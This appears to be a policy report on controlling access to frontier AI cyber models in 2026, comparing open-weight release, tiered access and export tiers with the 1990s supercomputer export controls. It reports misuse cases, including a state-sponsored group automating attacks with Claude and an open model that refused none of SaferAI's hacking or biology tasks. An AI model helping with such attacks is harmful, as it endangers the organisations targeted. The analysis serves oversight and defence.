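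In June 2026, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable, Tokyo's Sakana AI and Beijing's 360 Security launched models as alternatives, according to *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) reported that new doubts about the reliability of American AI could help the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.AI. These reports show that competitors hoped to gain customers, but they do not establish that any did.

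RUSI expects a slower shift, in which countries rely more on open-weight models and on systems built for their own languages. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek in Africa and Latin America. Low prices would drive much of this shift even without American restrictions, so officials should not blame the restrictions for all of it, an easy mistake to make, as the satellite dispute shows.

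### Releasing or withholding weights

The case for releasing a model's weights is strongest when attackers already have something as good. R Street, a free-market American think tank, cites tests by Aisle, a company that sells software repair. Aisle gave cheap open-weight models the code in which Mythos Preview had found well-known flaws. All eight models found the main flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Another model worked out the core of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. If small free models can do this, withholding a larger one keeps less from attackers than its developer might suppose. An open release also lets any defender examine private code without sending it to another company.

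The strongest objection to Aisle's result is that its models started with the relevant code, whereas Mythos Preview had to find it in an entire operating system. Searching millions of lines and turning a flaw into a working attack are the harder parts of the job. In the joint British and American tests on browser software, which required building an attack, Kimi K3 was far behind the strongest closed models. Aisle also has a commercial interest in its result.

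Supporters of withholding a model argue that if everyone gets it on the same day, attackers may use it first. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* warns that criminals can adopt AI faster than hospitals and utilities can, because criminals face fewer rules and practical constraints. Since nobody can undo a release of weights, this risk is a good reason to wait while the danger is uncertain.

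Supporters of open release can fairly respond here too that waiting works only while nobody else publishes. Closed access also doesn't prevent misuse. In late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's commercially available model, Claude, to automate most of an attack on about thirty targets, according to Anthropic's account, which RUSI cites. The group added its own software around the model, and RUSI considers such tools and the operator's skill crucial to what an attacker can achieve. Anthropic was able to investigate the attack and close the accounts, which would have been impossible if the group had been using downloaded weights.

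The record of misuse is hard to interpret because developers of closed models can detect attacks and publish reports about them, but nobody sees what an attacker does with a private copy of an open model. A count of known incidents would therefore make open models look safer than they are.

The evidence on defensive use is biased the other way, because companies like to publicise what their models find. Anthropic published a count of the flaws Glasswing's partners found with its closed model, but nobody keeps a comparable count for defenders who run open-weight models privately.

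The benefits of openly releasing ordinary language and office models clearly outweigh the risks, because withholding them would deny an adversary very little. But the developer of the first model with a new and dangerous skill has good reason to withhold its weights for the months in which defenders can fix the weaknesses it could exploit. That reason becomes much weaker once an equivalent model is free to download.

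### Defenders left waiting

R Street objects to tiered access even for those first months. During the June suspension, it argued that attackers would keep looking for capable models while banks, hospitals and utilities waited for permission to use the best ones. It also argued that a bank should beat an attacker who has the same AI, because the bank can examine its own source code directly and repair each flaw permanently.

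The think tank also argues that selection favours large companies. Most of Glasswing's early members were well known, and many were also among the first users of OpenAI's restricted cyber model. Developers who depend on official approval have a reason to spend money on lawyers and lobbyists rather than on better products, and start-ups are less able to afford this.

The point about favoured firms is sound, and the two months of lobbying over Glasswing support it. The point about defenders is less consistent. R Street says public models are nearly as good, because Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 per cent on a test of reproducing real software flaws, against 83.1 per cent for Mythos Preview. If so, a bank that was refused Mythos could still do most of the same work with Opus. Restricting Mythos withholds the same extra capability from excluded defenders as it does from attackers.

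The argument therefore depends on who would make better use of that extra skill. A software company would probably use it better than an attacker, because it has the source code and can send a fix to every customer. A hospital usually has neither the code nor the staff, so giving everyone the model at once would help attackers more than it helped the hospital. This supports admitting many software makers quickly, including small ones, but not opening the model to anyone who pays. Anthropic's programme has been closer to this approach since October, when the company began taking applications for all its cyber tiers.

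### Who makes the decision

RUSI makes a different criticism, which would apply even if officials chose every user well. It describes the events of 2026 as "securitisation", a term for treating an issue as a threat so urgent that a small circle can decide it outside ordinary politics. OpenAI had already limited access to a model in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in stages so that people could study its effects. In RUSI's view, the change in 2026 was that security officials began deciding who may use a model, under a classified threshold and without public debate.

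RUSI expects three kinds of harm. First, access becomes fragmented because every company and government sets its own terms, and even outside testers can't agree on how much access they need. Second, countries other than the United States are left out. Third, a company that negotiates alone with the US government can't easily refuse the government's requests, especially if being a trusted partner helps it win government contracts. RUSI also worries that the focus on frontier models draws effort away from basic protections such as secure logins.

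Under the earlier encryption controls, officials could refuse a licence for classified reasons, and applicants had no independent body to appeal to. Almost every company the National Research Council consulted said decisions were unpredictable. Some companies avoided anything officials might reject, and small ones were the most likely to leave encryption out altogether. AI developers that can't tell what officials will reject have the same reason to hold back harmless features.

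Secrecy has some advantages for a regulator. The council acknowledged that when rules are clear, companies do as much as the rules allow and design products to get around them. Urgent threats also leave little time for consultation. RUSI wants officials to publish what triggers a review and what a trusted partner must do, and to limit their own access to what the review needs. It isn't asking them to publish their tests or stop reviewing models. It asks, for example, whether 30 days is the shortest period in which officials can review a model, or just the one the parties could agree on.

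The European Union shows that a government can examine models under public rules. The AI Act lets its AI Office request information, evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts. Developers are wary of this access, but they can read the law and challenge a decision. The American approach is faster, which matters when a model may be dangerous within days. A reasonable compromise would let officials act at once but require them to give reasons and face review soon afterwards.

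### A break-even calculation

Officials can rarely put a reliable value on a month of delay. They can more easily work out how much that month would have to be worth to justify the restriction, and then judge whether that value is plausible.

benefit needed per month of delay = (months in force × cost per month) ÷ months of delay gained

Suppose a government bars foreign sales of a frontier cyber model for six months, and the developer loses $200 million in sales each month. If the national loss is 15 per cent of lost sales, near the middle of Elwell's range, the country loses $30 million a month. Suppose also that slower repairs by excluded defenders cost the country another $20 million a month. The total is $50 million a month, or $300 million over six months. All the figures except Elwell's range are invented.

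The last column of the table converts the result into a risk. It shows how much each month of delay would have to reduce the chance of a major attack in that month, assuming such an attack would cost $10 billion.

| Delay gained | Benefit needed per month of delay | Reduction needed in the monthly chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | $60 million | 0.6 percentage points |
| 3 months | $100 million | 1 percentage point |
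| 1 month | $300 million | 3 percentage points |
| None | No benefit could justify it | None would be enough |

Uncertainty about the delay matters more here than uncertainty about the economic loss. Across Elwell's range of 5 to 35 per cent, the benefit needed for a five-month delay runs from $36 million to $108 million a month. If the delay is one month instead of five, the benefit needed is five times as high. Officials should therefore put most of their effort into finding out what the adversary could already get elsewhere.

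Lasting damage belongs in the calculation as a one-off cost. If permanently losing some foreign customers cost the country $150 million, the benefit needed to justify a five-month delay would rise from $60 million to $90 million a month. If admitting vetted foreign defenders instead halved the monthly cost without shortening the delay, the benefit needed would fall from $60 million to $30 million a month.

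The calculation also shows the cost of keeping a control too long. If a rival publishes an equivalent model after three months, the restriction can't add any further delay. A government that ended it then would have spent $150 million, so each month of delay would need to be worth $50 million to justify the spending. If the government kept the restriction for the full six months, it would spend $300 million for the same three months of delay, and each would need to be worth $100 million.

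## Reviewing the tiers and moving technologies between them

A government has to keep reviewing its tiers because a restriction can keep costing money after it stops being useful, and a product that officials once judged harmless can turn out to be dangerous. The closest precedent is the American system for controlling fast computers in the 1990s and early 2000s, which sorted countries into groups and set a speed limit that officials had to keep raising.

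### Speed limits for computers

Fast computers help states design nuclear weapons, break codes and run military operations, so the US government required licences to export them. It measured the computers' speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In January 1996, the Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*). A country's tier depended on its record on weapons proliferation, its relations with the United States and the risk that it would pass computers on.

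| Tier | Examples | Computers that needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Australia | None |
| 2 | Latin America, South-East Asia, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military users, above 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea | Practically all fast computers, and officials refused nearly every request |

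The limit that caused the most argument was the one for civilian buyers in tier 3.

| Announced | Limit |
|---|---|
| 1992 (before the tiers) | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 (before the tiers) | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000, now for military buyers too |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. From July 1999 it doubled every seven or eight months. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 limit a shop in Beijing would have needed an American licence to import the faster models.

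Congress worried that the White House was loosening export controls too much. In November 1997 it passed a law that made exporters notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If the Commerce, Defense, State or Energy department objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise this notification level, but only 180 days after sending Congress a report justifying the change. Taking a country out of tier 3 required 120 days' notice.

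In August 2000 President Clinton raised the licence limit to 28,000 MTOPS with immediate effect, but the notice period kept the notification level at 12,500 until the following February. For six months, exporters had to report shipments that no longer needed a licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, when the administration revised its 1995 limits, it had aimed for levels that would stay effective for at least six months. A new level could therefore be out of date by the time the notice period ended. Congress cut the period to 60 days in October 2000.

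### What the auditors found

Between 1998 and 2006, GAO, which audits the government for Congress, repeatedly found that changes to the controls were poorly justified. In 1998 it found that tier 3 countries could not freely buy anything faster than 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, and that American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors there. The government had therefore raised the civilian limit to 7,000 MTOPS before foreign competition justified it.

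By 2000 the limits had the opposite fault. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reported that engineers had linked unrestricted computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that a cluster was easier to build than to run, because without a manufacturer's software its operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. A cluster was therefore less useful than a manufacturer's machine of the same speed, but a determined weapons programme could still run one.

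The president's report in August 2000 also covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses for computers up to the new limit, although the law required it to cover all of them. It didn't assess how any of those uses would affect American security. Officials instead set the limit just above the speed of a computer that manufacturers expected to sell widely early in 2001. When the limit rose to 190,000, GAO found that the justification again focused on which computers buyers could get.

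The Defense Department answered that listing every use was impractical because there were so many and computers changed so fast. That is a fair objection to the law's wording, but it doesn't excuse the lack of a short statement of which uses mattered most. Without one, nobody could tell what the country lost each time the limit went up.

### A new way of measuring speed

The government had known for years that MTOPS was a bad measure. A study it commissioned said so in 1995, but the replacement took effect only in April 2006. In its notice of the change, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) explained that the old formula treated cheap mass-market machines much like specially built "vector" computers, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and matter more for weapons work. It also counted simple operations that every home computer could do, which could double a machine's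 apparent speed. The new formula counts only high-precision arithmetic and weights it by the type of machine:

adjusted speed = trillions of operations per second × 0.9 for vector machines, or × 0.3 for others

Machines that scored above 0.75 needed a licence for tier 3. A vector machine that performed 2 trillion operations a second scored 1.8 and therefore needed one, while an ordinary cluster of the same speed scored 0.6 and did not.

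The new measure was better, but the government still chose the limit carelessly. *President’s Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that GAO could not determine why officials had picked 0.75, because they had not recorded the steps. The officials had relied partly on a public list of supercomputers whose owners supply their own figures. Since 2002 the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers under extensive conditions, and the change freed 28 of them from both the licence requirement and the conditions.

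Delays continued. The notice that Visual Compliance reprints shows that Wassenaar members agreed to raise the limit again in December 2009, but the president's report did not reach Congress until February 2011.

### What carries over to AI

A fourteen-month delay inconvenienced computer makers, but it would make an AI tier meaningless. Open-weight models trail closed ones by three to four months in general ability and by four to seven months in cyber skills. If a government had to give 180 days' notice before relaxing a restriction, a free equivalent would often have been out for half a year by the time the change took effect. Even a 60-day notice period is half to two thirds as long as the lag in general ability. Officials should be able to relax a restriction within days of confirming that an equivalent exists, and report to the legislature afterwards.

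A developer can give a modest model better tools, or set several models to work together, and get results that none of them could produce alone. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that important capabilities increasingly come from such systems, while current rules apply to single models. A review should therefore compare a restricted model with the best system an adversary could assemble from unrestricted parts.

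The American arrangement for covered frontier models has few features that would keep it up to date. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) infers that the threshold will move with the frontier, because the benchmark is to be "developed and maintained". Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), points out that officials can widen or narrow the scope without telling the public. The White House order sets no expiry date for designations, includes no procedure for removing them, and states that it creates no rights enforceable in court.

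### A review procedure

A review every three months would suit cyber models, since at least one review would normally take place before a free equivalent appeared. Some events should prompt a review before the next scheduled one.

| Trigger | What officials check | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody releases a comparable open-weight model | Whether it matches the restricted model on the skill that caused concern | Lift export restrictions; keep safeguards at home if the danger remains |
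| A foreign developer sells an equivalent | The same, and whether an adversary can buy it | Lift restrictions on countries that can buy it |
| A test or an incident reveals a new skill | Whether another team can reproduce it | Move the model up a tier |
| Thieves take the weights | Who has them and whether copies are spreading | Give more defenders access at once; keep other users out |

Theft is the least obvious case. Once a hostile state steals a model's weights, withholding the model from that state achieves nothing, but criminals may still not have it. Defenders need the model more urgently than before because they face an attacker who has it.

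Governments should revisit the inward decision at the same meetings. A hospital tool that relied on one foreign supplier can move to a lower tier when a second model passes its clinical tests, and should move back up if that supplier withdraws.

#### Testing foreign availability

American export rules already include a suitable test, the foreign-availability assessment. According to GAO, it determines whether items of comparable quality and quantity are available from non-American sources, making the control ineffective. In 2006, the law did not require officials to use this test, and they did not use it.

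For AI, officials should change the test to ask whether they can still restrict a source, wherever it is. A test that counted only foreign sources would ignore Amazon's Ergo, which is American but which anyone can download.

Quality depends on how many tasks the testers use. Suppose a restricted model solves 80 per cent of a set of hacking tasks and an open-weight model solves 72 per cent. The margin of error on the difference is roughly

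1.96 × √[(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.72 × 0.28) ÷ number of tasks]

With 50 tasks the margin of error is about 17 percentage points, so the 8-point gap could be chance and the models count as equal. With 500 tasks the margin is about 5 points, and the restricted model is clearly better. An official who wanted to lift a restriction could therefore do so by running a small test, so the rules should set the number of tasks and the size of gap that matters before anyone knows the scores.

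Quantity is sufficient if an adversary could run the model for as many users as it needs. Russia, China and India had all built fast computers by 1998, but GAO believed their capabilities were limited, so the existence of those machines was little evidence of adequate supply. Similarly, an adversary that can download an open-weight model may not be able to run it for enough users if that takes a data centre full of restricted chips.

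#### Expiry and appeal

Every restriction should end on a set date unless officials renew it and give reasons. For a cyber model, six months is a sensible first term, with renewals of three months. Without an end date, the developer has to prove that a restriction is pointless, often without seeing the evidence behind it. De Mooy wants the same principle applied to the government's review before release, so that the developer may proceed if officials reach the deadline without a decision. A developer could exploit this default by withholding information until the deadline passes, so the countdown should pause until officials have what they asked for.

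De Mooy would also limit officials to five decisions: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a short delay for more evidence, or restriction under a named law. Officials would have to give written reasons for each decision, which could be appealed to another authority. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, would let the government restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and an override by Congress.

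Appeals have to be quick, because a ruling that takes six months may come after a free equivalent of the technology has been released. A panel with security clearance could hear classified evidence and decide within about two weeks, leaving slower questions of law to the courts. Both developers who think a tier is too strict and defenders who think it is too loose should be able to appeal.

The panel would also need facts from someone outside the agency it is judging. At present the director of the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models first. These centres take no money from the developers they would assess, but they depend on contracts with the defence agencies, so they would be a better check on companies than on the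 government.

### When a product on sale proves dangerous

Officials sometimes learn that a product already on sale is more dangerous than they thought. If it is a closed model, its developer can still repair or withdraw it, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

Governments can sometimes get physical exports returned or moved. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold an American computer without a licence to a Chinese military research institute, and it was back in the United States that November. Russia evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, and after two years of negotiation agreed to move them to a commercial centre. In both cases the machines and their locations were known. With open weights there may be thousands of copies, nobody has a list of who holds them, and a person who returned one could keep another. AISI, quoted in The Decoder,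 describes this as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

The problem has already arisen with GLM 5.3, which anyone could download by 29 October 2026, when Epoch AI reported the model's attacks on Firefox. Built-in refusals offer little reassurance. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that an earlier version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it.

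Officials can still make misuse less convenient by stopping domestic companies from hosting such a model, and they can ask its developer to hold back the next version. Fixing the weakness the model exploits will usually do more good. In Firefox's case, getting published fixes to users sooner would leave attackers less time. The last chance to be cautious about a model with a new skill is before its weights are released.

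### Twelve months in the life of one model

The model in this timeline is hypothetical. Its full version will attempt almost any hacking task for an approved user.

| Month | What happens | Who can use the full version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tests show that it can break into a simulated company network, which no open-weight model can do. Officials restrict it for six months and begin a 30-day review. | The developer and the government |
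| 1 | The review ends. | 60 makers of operating systems, browsers and network equipment |
| 3 | The first quarterly review finds no equivalent. | 400 more organisations, including security firms that serve hospitals |
| 4 | After officials test its safeguards, a version that refuses to plan attacks goes on general sale. | No change |
| 6 | The restriction reaches its expiry date. Officials renew it for three months and publish their reasons. | Any security team that passes identity and account checks |
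| 7 | A foreign developer publishes the weights of a model that seems as good, which triggers a review. | No change |
| 8 | A 500-task test and a second laboratory confirm the match. Officials lift the restriction a month early. | Any business, at home or abroad, that proves its identity |
| 12 | The developer finds no more misuse than before and puts the full version on general sale, with monitoring. | Any customer |

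The first partners had six months with the model before attackers could download an equivalent. Organisations that joined in month 3 had four months, and those that joined in month 6 had one. Admitting defenders early therefore helped them more than a longer restriction would have. If the old 180-day notice rule had applied, the restriction would have lasted until month 14, seven months after the equivalent came out.

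In 2026, Anthropic moved faster than this timeline. According to Nolan (2026), it first judged its Mythos-class models too dangerous to release. It made wider access depend on building sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale nine weeks after the restricted preview, and the government's order followed three days later. Under the timeline, officials test the safeguards before month 4, so they can object before the model has paying customers.

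### Signs that a scheme is failing

| Sign | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Officials renew every restriction and nothing moves down | The reviews are a formality |
| Nobody can say which harm a threshold prevents | Officials are following the market, as they did with computers |
| Adversaries reach the restricted level by combining unrestricted products | The scheme covers single products and ignores systems |
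| Inspectors spend time on items that no longer matter | Old rules survive after the threshold moves |
| Most defenders get access after an open equivalent appears | Vetting is too slow |
| Developers can't predict whether a model will be covered | The criteria are secret or keep changing |
| The government stops publishing test results | Outsiders can no longer check its decisions |

In January 2002, inspectors in the computer scheme had a backlog of about 700 checks on exported machines, some of which were by then too slow to need controlling. The Bureau of Industry and Security admitted in 2006 that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" an old speed figure in one part of the rules while raising the limit elsewhere. De Mooy cites reports that the administration told CAISI, days after the June order, to stop publishing assessments of models.

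The people who run a scheme are unlikely to report such faults themselves, so an outside auditor should look for them every year. GAO's experience suggests that the auditor also needs a way to make officials respond. GAO asked for an expert panel in 2000, but the Commerce Department did not convene it until 2004, and by 2006 the government had still not assessed the security risk of computer exports. De Mooy goes further and suggests that a scheme should lapse or return to the legislature for renewal if officials repeatedly fail to report on their reviews.
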